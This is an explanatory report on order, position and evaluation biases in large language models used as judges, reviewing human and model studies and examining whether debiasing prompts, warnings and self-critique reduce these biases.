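# Can prompt engineering remove order and evaluation biases in large language models?

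## What procedural biases are and how they are measured

People increasingly use large language models to make judgments, such as grading essays, screening job applications, choosing the better of two answers or estimating how strong a legal case is. These judgments should depend on the material, but they can also depend on the procedure, which means the order in which the material is presented and the questions asked along the way.

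A procedural bias is a change in a judgment caused by how the information or questions are presented, when the information itself stays the same. Suppose a model reads the evidence against a defendant, then the evidence in the defendant's favour, and rates the probability of guilt at 5 on a 10-point scale. When it reads the same two passages in the opposite order, it gives a 6. Because the evidence is identical, a researcher can detect the error without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. This makes procedural bias easier to detect than most errors of judgment. It is also narrower than bias in the everyday sense of prejudice against a group.

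The usual remedy for procedural biases is to rewrite the instructions. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Prompt engineering*, defines prompt engineering as writing effective instructions so that a model consistently produces what the developer requires. This seems a natural remedy because procedural biases make a model less consistent, but whether it works may depend on the bias.

### Evidence order, option position and interim judgment

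An order effect is a change in a judgment when the same items or pieces of evidence appear in a different order. A recency effect favours whatever came last, and a primacy effect favours whatever came first. People readily show order effects. In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) recount a Gallup poll about the honesty of the American politicians Clinton and Gore. Among respondents asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest and 68% said the same of Gore. Among those asked about Gore first, 60% called Gore honest and 57% said the same of Clinton.

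Procedural biases are a particular concern in court. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026), which tested two OpenAI models on simplified criminal cases, cites an earlier experiment with human jurors by Costabile and Klein. Incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it came late, even though the jurors had been told to withhold judgment until they had heard everything. In that experiment, at least, a plain instruction did not remove the order effect.

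Position bias is an order effect in which a model comparing options or answers favours one because of its position. A model taking a multiple-choice test may lean towards option B whatever B contains, and a model comparing two essays may lean towards the one it reads first. Bessis and colleagues distinguish position bias from the effect of evidence order. Position bias arises when the model chooses a response, whereas evidence order affects how it combines information as it reads, and a model could show either effect without the other.

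*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines position bias formally. Each question comes with a set of segments, such as four answer options. An ideal model has the same average score under any two orders of those segments, a property called permutation invariance. A model has position bias if its average score changes when the correct segment moves. The paper also applies the term to sets of long documents of which only one contains the answer. Earlier models often did worse when that document was in the middle. This case is closer to an evidence-order effect, because the model has to use the documents rather than choose among them.

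The remaining form, evaluation bias, occurs when the order stays the same but an earlier request for a judgment changes the final judgment. For example, an employer might ask a model for a first impression of a candidate after the CV and for a final score after the references. The model shows evaluation bias if the final score differs from the one it would have given without the first question. Bessis and colleagues point out that many real workflows ask for an early judgment before a final one, including preliminary screenings, early risk assessments and stepwise reviews.

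### The human studies behind evaluation bias

Research on advertising images first revealed the effect. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, ran three experiments with students at Swansea University. In the second, which has the simplest design, twenty students saw pairs of made-up adverts for insurance and smartphones, one with a pleasant image and one with an unpleasant image. They rated adverts by answering "how does this advert make you feel?" on a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). Each student saw every pair twice, in separate blocks of trials, and rated both adverts in one block but only the second in the other.

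When participants rated the first advert before seeing the second, they rated an unpleasant second advert lower and a pleasant one higher. The unpleasant advert's average rating was 4.36 without the interim rating and 3.81 with it, while the pleasant advert's average rose from 5.60 to 6.63. The adverts appeared in the same order within each comparison, so an order effect cannot explain the differences.

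The other two experiments gave weaker evidence of the same effect. In the first, which had 54 students, the second advert combined a pleasant and an unpleasant image, because White and colleagues suspected that the effect needed mixed feelings. Ratings shifted by about 0.3 points in each direction. In the third, with 41 students and a fresh set of images, the interim rating raised the pleasant advert from 5.52 to 6.29 but lowered the unpleasant one only from 2.60 to 2.43. The paper reports this last difference as significant, but its t statistic of 1.92 on 40 degrees of freedom falls just short of the usual two-tailed threshold of 2.02.

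Simple anchoring, in which a judgment is pulled toward a value the judge has just seen, does not explain the shift, because the second rating moved away from the first. White and colleagues tested a looser version in the third experiment by showing 21 of the students a random number between 2 and 8, presented as another participant's rating of the first advert. The number had almost no correlation with the students' own ratings of the second advert (0.06 in one order, −0.01 in the other). With only 21 students, this result can rule out a strong anchoring effect but can hardly rule out a weak one.

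White and colleagues had predicted the effect from a model that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics but not its physics. The model represents a person's feeling as an arrow, with "positive" and "negative" as two directions at right angles. The probability of a positive rating is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the positive direction. To use invented angles, a pleasant advert might leave the arrow 20 degrees short of the positive direction, and an unpleasant advert might then turn it by 60 degrees, past positive and towards negative. The arrow ends 40 degrees beyond positive, so the probability of a positive rating is 0.59. In this model, rating a feeling also changes it. If the person answers "positive" between the two adverts, the arrow moves exactly onto the positive direction, so the same turn leaves it 60 degrees beyond positive and the probability falls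 to 0.25.

The 2020 study named the effect and tested it in workplaces. White and colleagues gave a 94-question survey to 868 employees of 84 organisations, in four separate runs. Each person rated their business unit's strategy twice on a seven-point scale, once after rating the general state of the organisation and once after only thinking about it. In the first run, among people who rated strategy lower than the organisation, strategy ratings averaged 4.46 after rating the organisation and 5.15 after only thinking about it. Among people who rated strategy higher, the averages in the same two conditions were 5.91 and 5.35.

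These numbers deserve less weight than the sample size suggests. The researchers could not decide in advance which question a respondent would feel good about, so they grouped respondents afterwards, using the same strategy rating whose change they wanted to measure. Anyone who happened to give an unusually low strategy rating was more likely to land in the "lower" group, and that person's other strategy rating would tend to be higher by chance alone. Because survey ratings contain random variation, the sorting somewhat favours one direction of effect, although White and colleagues argue that it leaves the direction open. The laboratory experiments do not have this weakness, because the researchers chose the images beforehand. The survey also does not settle which theory is correct, because an older model, in which people adjust a running belief as each item arrives, fitted the data about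 as well as the quantum one.

The effect can differ in language models. Bessis and colleagues found that an interim guilt rating raised the final rating of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whichever evidence came last. They call this upward shift a measurement bias. It differs from the human pattern, which amplifies the effect of the latest evidence and so can move the rating up or down.

### Why order should not matter

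The standard of comparison is Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for how evidence should change a belief. Suppose the odds of guilt before any evidence are even, 1 to 1. One item of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that it is four times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. Another has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so it is three times as probable if the defendant is innocent. The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by both ratios.

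The odds start at 1:1. The incriminating item multiplies them by 4, and the exonerating item multiplies them by 1/3. If the incriminating item comes first, the odds go to 4:1 and then to 4:3; if the exonerating item comes first, they go to 1:3 and then to 4:3. The final probability is 4/7, or about 57%, in both cases because multiplication gives the same product in either order.

The order still doesn't matter when the two items bear on each other, say because two witnesses talked before testifying. The likelihood ratio for the second item then has to take the first into account, so the individual ratios differ between the two orders, but their product is still the likelihood ratio of the pair. In general, P(A)P(B|A) = P(B)P(A|B), since both sides equal the probability of A and B together.

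Giving an interim judgment should not change the final one either. A judge who reports a figure halfway through will say 80% in one order and 25% in the other, and both are correct given the evidence so far. Reporting a figure adds no evidence about the crime, so the final answer remains 57%.

Recency bias breaks the rule by making an item's weight depend on its position. For example, a reader might give the last item its full weight but take the square root of the first item's likelihood ratio. With the incriminating item first, the final odds of guilt are 2 × 1/3, or 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. With the exonerating item first, they are about 0.58 × 4, or 2.3 to 1, a probability of 70%. The order alone determines whether the reader considers guilt more likely than not.

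An exception that matters for language models is that order is sometimes informative. A search engine puts the most relevant result at the top, and a later laboratory test may correct an earlier one. White and colleagues note in the 2020 study that classical probability can accommodate order effects if one conditions on the order, which means treating it as another piece of evidence with its own likelihood ratio. In an experiment that ratio is 1, because the researcher set the order without regard to the truth.

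Bessis and colleagues suggest that the recency effect they observed may reflect ordinary language, in which later statements often serve as updates or conclusions. If so, the model favors the last paragraph because doing so works for most texts, although it doesn't work when the order is arbitrary. Prompting might therefore help, since a sentence stating that the order is arbitrary would give the model information it otherwise lacks.

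### The models and the advice

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually those of other models. Companies use them because human graders are slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes a healthcare company that summarises patients' questions with a cheap model and assesses the summaries with a stronger one. Position bias directly threatens the reliability of such a judge, since it may favour a system because of the position of its answer.

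A developer who sets up a model as a judge usually writes a system prompt, which gives the model general instructions before the task. Newer OpenAI models use a "developer message" for this, and it takes priority over what the end user types. The case, essays or answers to be judged follow in a separate message. Most of the advice about bias concerns the system prompt, because the same wording there applies to every case.

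Models also differ in whether they reason in writing before they answer. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to do this. Li and colleagues used its shortest form, which adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A thinking model produces long reasoning before it answers without being asked, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI calls these "reasoning models".

This report considers six kinds of prompting advice. An expert role tells the model to respond as, for example, an experienced judge, in the hope that expertise will make it more resistant to bias. An appeal to careful deliberation tells it to take its time and be thorough. A demand for justification tells it to be ready to defend its answer with specific points from the text. Bessis and colleagues took these three from OpenAI's documentation for their experiment. Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model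 to reason step by step. An instruction to ignore order might read: "The sequence of the two answers is random and has no bearing on their quality." A bias warning names the bias and tells the model not to be influenced by it, as in "Judges often favour the first answer they read. Do not do this."

Some of these prompts are more similar in wording than in effect. Asking a model to think carefully does not by itself produce written reasoning. If the task allows only a single number as the response, a model without built-in thinking cannot work through the problem in writing, even if the system prompt tells it to take care. Chain-of-thought prompting allows it to do so. Asking for a justification may or may not, depending on whether the model has to write the justification down and whether it does so before or after the answer.

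OpenAI's current guidance treats the two types of model differently. For models in general, it recommends that a developer message open with an "Identity" section, which sets out the assistant's purpose, style and goals and is where an expert role would normally go, followed by instructions, examples and context. For reasoning models, it recommends short, direct prompts and advises against chain-of-thought prompts. Since these models already reason internally, asking them to "think step by step" or "explain your reasoning" is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder them. This page dates from the time of o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI gives similar advice for the later GPT-5.5, recommending that developers describe the desired outcome and leave out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

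According to OpenAI, at least one popular technique, asking for step-by-step reasoning, is out of date for a whole class of its models. OpenAI also warns that different snapshots within one model family could respond differently to the same prompt. It recommends that developers keep to one snapshot and build tests that track how the prompt performs. By this advice, a prompt that removed position bias in one version would need testing again in the next.

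### Measuring a bias and a change in it

For a judge that compares two answers, the simplest measure is swap consistency, the share of comparisons in which the model picks the same answer in both orders. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of essays twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks the same essay both times in 80 pairs, its swap consistency is 80%. The other 20 pairs show the direction of any bias. If the judge chose the first slot both times in 17 of them and the second slot both times in 3, it leans towards the first slot. An even split of 10 and 10 would suggest inconsistency of the kind that also appears when a model gets the same prompt twice.

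High swap consistency does not prove that a judge is good. A judge that always picks the longer essay has a swap consistency of 100%. Picking at random gives about 50%, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

Researchers can compare accuracy across answer positions when questions have a known answer. Li and colleagues place the correct option in slot A for every question in a test and record the score, then do the same for B, C and D. They then subtract the worst score from the best. If a model gets 84% with the correct answer in A, 79% in B, 78% in C and 75% in D, the gap is 9 points.

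This measure has two weaknesses. Chance variation alone produces some gap, because the best of four scores is always at least as high as the worst, so a one-point gap on a short test may be due only to chance. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the average. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly when the right option is in one slot, and questions 21 to 100 when it is in another. The score is 80% both times and the gap is zero, although moving the option changed whether the model answered correctly on 40 questions.

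For ratings, the order effect is the average rating in one order minus the average in the other. A prompt's effect on this bias is the order effect under the new prompt minus the order effect under the old one, which statisticians call a difference of differences. Suppose that under the old prompt a model rates guilt at 6.0 when the incriminating evidence comes last and 4.5 when it comes first, an order effect of 1.5. Under the new prompt the ratings are 5.6 and 4.6, an order effect of 1.0. The difference of differences is −0.5, so the new prompt has removed a third of the bias. A prompt that only made the model more lenient, lowering every rating by a point, would score zero because the order effect would stay the same.

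Reversing two blocks of evidence changes both which block the model reads last and how far each block is from the start and end of the prompt, so reversal alone cannot show which change causes the bias. Bessis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own design and propose using filler text to separate the two effects. The distinction matters for explaining the bias, but not for someone who only wants a stable rating.

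Evaluation bias can be measured the same way, by subtracting the final rating without an interim judgment from the final rating with one. This must be done separately for each order, as the invented figures below show. They set out what four different prompts might do to a model whose final guilt rating, before any of them is applied, rises by 0.8 points after an interim rating in both orders.

| Result of the new prompt | Effect of interim rating, exonerating evidence last | Effect of interim rating, incriminating evidence last | Average |
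|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, for comparison | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Bias removed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bias reduced | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Bias changed in form | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Bias increased | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

A removed bias and a bias that has changed form have the same average. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the prompt had removed the bias, when it had turned a measurement bias into something like the human pattern of White and colleagues. Order effects can change form too, for instance when a warning against favouring the last item makes a model favour the first. A leftover shift of 0.3 is harmless in a rough ranking but decisive for a case just below a cut-off, so how much a reduced bias matters depends on the use.

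Removal is also the hardest of these outcomes to establish, because it requires showing that a bias is absent. Suppose the order effect under a new prompt is 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.3. The effect is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the bias is gone, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.0. The data are consistent with no bias and also with a bias of a full point. To show removal, a researcher has to state beforehand how small a bias would be negligible, perhaps 0.1 points in either direction, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that range.

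It is just as easy to go wrong when comparing two prompts, because the order effect can be significant under one and not the other even when the difference between them is not significant. If the effect is 0.7 under the old prompt and 0.4 under the new one, each with a standard error of 0.3, only the first is significant. But the difference is −0.3 with a standard error of about 0.42, well within the range of chance. These results are consistent with no change, but also with a drop of a whole point.

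There are three views on whether prompting can remove these biases. The first is that better prompts are enough, because a suitable instruction or a request to reason makes the bias negligible. The second is that prompts change these biases without removing them, and only testing can show whether a new wording shrinks, reshapes or enlarges a bias. The third is that whoever runs the judgment should change the procedure rather than the wording, for instance by running each comparison in both orders and combining the verdicts.

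## The case that better prompts are enough

A capable language model can define position bias, give examples and explain why the order of two essays has no bearing on their quality. On this view, if the model still favours the first essay it reads, that is because it was asked only which essay was better and had no cue to consider order, not because it lacks the relevant knowledge. A sentence that mentions the bias at the right moment should therefore fix the problem, and adding one takes almost no effort.

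Advice to reduce these biases through prompting is easy to find. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts position bias in LLM judges at up to 10 to 15 percentage points. One of its remedies is to tell the judge that response order should not influence its evaluation, though it also recommends running each comparison in both orders.

### From stereotypes to order

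Early evidence for this view came from research on social bias. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The researchers added a request for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. In another condition, they also had the model write about how to avoid stereotyping before it answered. Together, these steps cut the bias score of the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, by 84%.

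The ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues attribute it to large models learning to follow instructions and learning what people mean by words like "bias" and "stereotype", which the prompts never defined. They also found that a model can overcorrect. In a test about admitting students to a law school course, the largest model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 points when asked the plain question. With the instruction and the written reasoning, it favoured Black students by 7 points.

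More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) turned five interventions that psychologists use against prejudice into procedures for language models. They compared these with eleven other methods on five bias benchmarks. The two procedures with the best average rank both had the model revise its own answers under guidance, one of them after extra training.

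In social bias, the cue that misleads the model is stated in the question, such as the grandfather's age or a student's race. Order is less visible, and an early attempt to warn models about it had little success. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, surveyed the research on such biases and borrowed two techniques from studies of human crowdworkers. One was a reminder, such as "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." The other was an instruction to predict how most people would answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, judging every pair twice with one feature changed.

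The reminder worked well against the bandwagon effect, the tendency to side with a majority. The prompt included an invented claim, such as that 80% of people preferred one of the answers. GPT-3.5 followed the supposed majority both times in 52% of pairs without the reminder and 26% with it. GPT-4's share fell from 21% to 14%. The request to answer like most people raised GPT-3.5's share to 96%.

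The reminder did almost nothing to reduce order bias. GPT-3.5 picked the same slot in both orders, and so contradicted itself, in 24.2% of pairs without the reminder and 23.6% with it. For GPT-4 the figures were 15.2% and 15.3%, but its lean towards the second slot grew from 2.8 points to 6.7. Sumita and colleagues report no significant change in order bias. Their discussion still lists it among the biases that the reminder reduced in GPT-3.5, though a fall of 0.6 points is weak evidence for that.

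### Warnings and self-debiasing in newer judges

Supporters of prompting can reply that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, were too weak to use the reminder. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the case with stronger models, suggesting that frontier models "already encode knowledge about cognitive biases but do not activate it by default". Jie Huang and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Yin, Wu and colleagues answer that a biased verdict is a habitual preference rather than a failure of reasoning, so the judge already has the knowledge it needs to correct it.

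The study used Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Gemma 4 26B from Google as judges. It covered seven biases with about 500 comparisons each. The baseline prompt already included instructions to be objective and "avoid any potential bias", and to reply with only the judge's choice.

Yin and colleagues compared this baseline with two methods. The first is a bias warning, which they call bias-aware prompting, and the judge still answers only once. They also describe the bias to the judge and explain that the feature in question does not indicate quality. For authority bias, a preference for answers that look scholarly, they tell the judge that fake citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct.

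The other method, self-debiasing, has the same model judge, critique the judgment and judge again. One of the test questions asks what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is "Nothing in particular happens", while the wrong one cites an invented 2021 paper to claim that phones die. Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer under the baseline prompt. The model then receives the question, both answers, the choice and a definition of authority bias. It reasons step by step about whether the choice shows that bias, then answers yes or no. The prompt tells it to say yes only on clear, specific evidence. Finally, the judge sees the question, both answers, its earlier choice and the critique, and makes a final decision. The critique is advisory, so the judge may keep its first choice.

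The table gives the results in the order baseline / warning / self-debiasing. The figures are accuracy, except for position bias, where they are swap consistency.

| Bias | What the test changes | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Order of the two answers | 0.874 / 0.856 / 0.918 | 0.800 / 0.839 / 0.782 | 0.837 / 0.864 / 0.878 |
| Verbosity | Wrong answer long, right answer bare | 0.940 / 0.952 / 0.986 | 0.950 / 0.944 / 0.958 | 0.764 / 0.754 / 0.916 |
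| Bandwagon | Claim that 90% prefer the wrong answer | 0.954 / 0.968 / 0.974 | 0.884 / 0.890 / 0.928 | 0.902 / 0.958 / 0.962 |
| Sentiment | Wrong answers cheerful, right answer gloomy | 0.864 / 0.908 / 0.898 | 0.862 / 0.860 / 0.894 | 0.789 / 0.812 / 0.825 |
| Authority | Wrong answer has invented citations | 0.788 / 0.906 / 0.844 | 0.712 / 0.828 / 0.824 | 0.510 / 0.748 / 0.656 |
| Confidence | Wrong answer certain, right answer hesitant | 0.990 / 0.990 / 0.994 | 0.924 / 0.960 / 0.962 | 0.928 / 0.964 / 0.962 |
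| Formatting | Wrong answer laid out like a textbook | 0.976 / 0.968 / 0.984 | 0.952 / 0.946 / 0.972 | 0.912 / 0.908 / 0.956 |

Self-debiasing raised scores for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, by as much as 15 points for Gemma on verbosity. The warnings raised 13 scores, lowered seven by no more than 1.8 points each, and left one unchanged.

Warnings worked best against authority bias. A warning raised Gemma's score from 0.510, close to random guessing, to 0.748. That gain is about eight standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. The warning also beat self-debiasing on this bias in all three models. Of Claude's 106 errors under the baseline prompt, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing corrected 28. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the critique in self-debiasing. In one example, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's discredited paper on autism confirmed.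 Claude noted in its critique that the paper was fraudulent but still found no bias, reasoning that the judge might have picked the wrong answer for its relevance. A model reads a warning before it chooses an answer, so it has no earlier choice to excuse.

A comparison with a specially trained model also helps the case for prompting. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) argue that surface-level instructions are too weak to change deep-rooted biases. When they told Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to avoid specific biases, its accuracy on the verbosity test rose only from 0.562 to 0.576, and its consistency on the position test rose from 0.534 to 0.558. The consistency measure is stricter because it counts a pair only if the judge picks the better answer both times. They then trained a separate detector to write the critique, which raised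 the two scores to 0.940 and 0.614.

Yin and colleagues tried the same detector on their newer judges. It lowered swap consistency in all three, from 0.837 to 0.604 for Gemma, although position bias was one of the four biases it was trained on. On three biases it wasn't trained on, it worsened five of nine scores, while self-debiasing improved all nine. At least for these judges, the judge's own critique was usually more useful than one from a small specialist model.

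A critique prompt can work without naming a specific bias. When Claude's critique prompt asked only about "any systematic bias", swap consistency reached 0.932, slightly above the 0.926 from a critique that named position bias in the same experiment. The general prompt did worse on authority bias, at 0.808 against 0.844. Presenting the earlier verdict as the model's own or as another model's made almost no difference, so the model doesn't seem to critique its own verdicts more leniently.

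The baseline judge gives only its choice, while self-debiasing adds step-by-step reasoning and a second decision. Yin and colleagues did not test a judge that reasons and decides again with no mention of bias, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from knowledge about bias.

Another problem with six of the seven tests is that the misleading feature is always on the wrong answer. A judge that always picked the answer without citations would score 100% on authority bias, and one that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on verbosity. These tests therefore cannot distinguish a judge that now ignores citations from one that now penalizes them. The law school result shows that this kind of overcorrection happens. A stricter test would also put citations on correct answers and check that accuracy does not drop on those answers.

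### The results for position bias

The position test avoids this weakness. It takes pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' responses, and presents each pair in both orders, so a judge that overcorrected and began to favour the second slot would contradict itself just as often as before. This makes it the fairest of the seven tests. On it, each method raised consistency in two of the three judges and lowered it in the third.

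The changes are meaningful only if they are large compared with the variation expected by chance. The standard error of a proportion p from n comparisons is √(p(1−p)/n). For Claude's baseline this is √(0.874 × 0.126/500), or about 0.015, and under the warning it is about 0.016. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.015² + 0.016²), or about 0.022. The same calculation for every model gives these figures.

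| Judge | Change with warning (standard error) | Change with self-debiasing (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.018 (0.022) | +0.044 (0.019) |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.039 (0.024) | −0.018 (0.026) |
| Gemma 4 26B | +0.027 (0.023) | +0.041 (0.022) |

None of the three changes under the warning reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The largest, for gpt-oss, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.09, so the warning's effect could be anything from slight harm to removing over 40% of the model's inconsistent verdicts.

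Self-debiasing does somewhat better. Claude's gain is 2.3 standard errors, and it held up when Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure for other parts of the study, with results of 0.912 and 0.926 compared with the original 0.918. Gemma's gain is just under two standard errors. The drop for gpt-oss, the only failure among the 21 combinations, is well within what chance could produce.

This calculation is cruder than necessary because each judge saw the same pairs under every prompt. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the pairs whose result changed, and compares the number that became consistent under the new prompt with the number that became inconsistent. If the prompt has no effect, these numbers should be about equal, and the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of their sum.

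The warning increased the number of pairs that gpt-oss judged consistently by about 20 out of 500. Whether chance could explain that gain depends on how many pairs changed in either direction. If 30 pairs improved and 10 got worse, the standard error would be √40, or about 6.3, and the gain would be clearly real. If 90 improved and 70 got worse, the standard error would be 12.6, and chance could explain the gain. The dividing line is about 100 changed pairs. The published totals don't show how many pairs changed, but anyone with the individual verdicts could easily count them.

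A paired test might show that a warning helps, but it could not show that the warning removes the bias. With the warning, the three judges still gave contradictory verdicts in 14% to 16% of pairs, and even Claude with self-debiasing did so in about 8%. Some of these reversals may be near-ties, but the paper doesn't break them down by slot, so we can't tell how much bias toward one slot remains.

The missing breakdown also matters because the warning covers only one direction of bias. It describes position bias as a preference for "whichever output appears first" and tells a judge that leans towards the first answer to reconsider the second. This advice pushes a judge that already favours the second answer in the wrong direction. GPT-4 favoured the second answer in Sumita and colleagues' experiments. If Claude does too, that could explain why the warning lowered its score, but so could chance.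 A warning that covered both directions would be easy to write and would make a better test.

The baseline prompt printed in the paper for comparing two answers asks which one is factually correct. The prompt with the position warning also changes the criteria, asking how closely each output follows the instruction, then how helpful, accurate and detailed it is. If the position test used that baseline, the result mixes the effect of the warning with the effect of the new criteria.

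### Why balancing answers is easier than judging them

A plain instruction about position can work when the model writes the questions itself. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write four-option multiple-choice questions and recorded where the correct answers fell. The placement was strongly biased. Llama models mostly favoured A, Qwen and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Almost all the models rarely used D.

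Tang and colleagues measure how unevenly a model distributes correct answers among four options by adding up how far each option's share is from 25%. Half of that total is the share of correct answers that would have to move to make the distribution even. On questions about news articles, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 0.85, so about 43% of its correct answers would have to move. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.57. With balanced prompting, which adds a sentence asking for a roughly balanced distribution of correct answers, both models scored close to zero.

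The instruction worked best in large models and in those trained to reason, while smaller ones still struggled. Larger models did not start out less biased. Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models in the study, scored only 0.20 on the same task without the instruction. The stronger models could correct the bias when told to, which is consistent with the case for prompting.

But balancing the positions of one's own answers is easier than judging without regard to order. The models wrote many questions in a single output, 16 for each news article. By the eleventh question, the first ten are in the model's context, so if six of their correct answers are at B, the model can put the next one at D. This takes only a simple count, and moving an answer doesn't change the question.

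A judge has none of these advantages. Its bias is the difference between the verdict it gives and the verdict it would have given with the answers in the other order, but it usually sees one pair of answers in only one order. If the first answer seems better, the judge has no direct way to tell how much of that impression comes from the answer's position. Balancing its verdicts between the two positions would not help either, since a judge that chose at random would also pick each position half the time.

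An experiment on repeated questions fits this explanation. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in one long conversation where the earlier answers stayed visible. When the question called for a random choice, usually among four options, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer 77% of the time in separate conversations and 29% in the long one. When the question asked for an opinion, the share fell only from 89% to 68%. Seeing its earlier answers let the model even out its random choices almost completely, but had much less effect on its opinions. Some of the repetition in its opinions may reflect a genuine preference, which there is no reason to remove.

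*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in three older models. On survey questions about opinions, the models picked the first option about 78% of the time. Prompts against the bias raised a score for independence from position by 40.5% on these questions, but the score fell by 0.9% on comparisons between two answers. The improvement is relative to a condition designed to bring out the bias, so it might be smaller against an ordinary prompt. Still, an opinion question has no correct answer, and a model can move away from the first option without assessing anything. To compare two answers fairly, it has to assess both without letting their order affect the result.

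## The case that prompts alter biases without removing them

The prompts that helped LLM judges most either named a particular bias or had the judge criticise its own verdict. Much everyday advice is more general, such as giving the model an expert role or asking it to think carefully. It rests on the assumption that a model told to judge well will also stop reacting to the order of the evidence. The engineer James Padolsey argues in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that prompt writers often rely on "anecdotes and untested folklore". On the second view of prompting, following such advice changes a model's judgments, but there is no reason to expect this to reduce a bias, let alone remove it.

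The most direct evidence for this view is an experiment by Bessis and colleagues. They measured an order effect and an evaluation bias on the same criminal cases, first with a plain prompt and then with three prompts of the recommended kind.

### The original experiment with judges and lay people

The design comes from research on people. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested 120 volunteers in Poland: 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. All read summaries of the same six real Polish cases.

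Each summary states the charge, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part. In one case, police search a man called Mateusz S. and find a powder. A field test indicates amphetamine, and he confesses to buying some. In the exonerating part, a laboratory identifies the powder as a different compound mixed with caffeine, neither of which is on the list of controlled substances.

The participants read the cases in paper booklets, usually at home, and rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Each person saw three cases with the incriminating part last and three with the exonerating part last. In three of the six cases, they also rated guilt after the first part.

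People gave higher final ratings when the incriminating part came last, which is a recency effect. The interim rating increased the effect of evidence order on the average final rating from 0.84 points to 1.77. White and colleagues had found this evaluation bias with adverts.

Participants worked unsupervised, so the researchers could not check that they read the parts in the intended order. A supervised repeat with 52 psychology students reproduced both effects. When the students judged the same cases again three weeks later, the order effect remained but the evaluation bias had gone. Many recognised the cases, so they may not have judged them afresh.

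### The same cases given to two language models

Bessis and colleagues gave English translations of the six cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024 release) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025 release). For each trial, a program randomly picked a case, an order and whether to ask for an interim rating. If there was no interim rating, the model read the whole case and gave a single rating. Otherwise, it read the charge and the first part, gave a rating, then read the second part and gave another, with its earlier answer still in the conversation. Nothing carried over from one trial to the next.

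Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials for each model under each prompt, or about 30 for each combination of case, order and rating condition. The baseline system prompt combined "You are a helpful assistant" with instructions similar to those the human participants received. They report these average final ratings.

| Who judged | Exonerating part last, no interim rating | Exonerating part last, interim rating | Incriminating part last, no interim rating | Incriminating part last, interim rating |
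|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

Both models showed a recency effect. For GPT-4o, the order effect was 1.23 points without an interim rating (4.77 − 3.54) and 1.80 with one (6.04 − 4.24), an average of about 1.5, compared with about 1.3 for humans. GPT-5.2's order effects were 0.23 and 0.60, an average of about 0.4.

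The interim rating affected people and the two models differently. In people, it lowered the final rating by 0.54 when the exonerating part came last and raised it by 0.39 when the incriminating part did. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27, which is the measurement bias. GPT-5.2 fell between the two patterns, as its final rating barely changed when the exonerating part came last (−0.04) and rose by 0.33 when the incriminating part did. Bessis and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, which could be anchoring on the earlier figure or the effect of having to answer twice.

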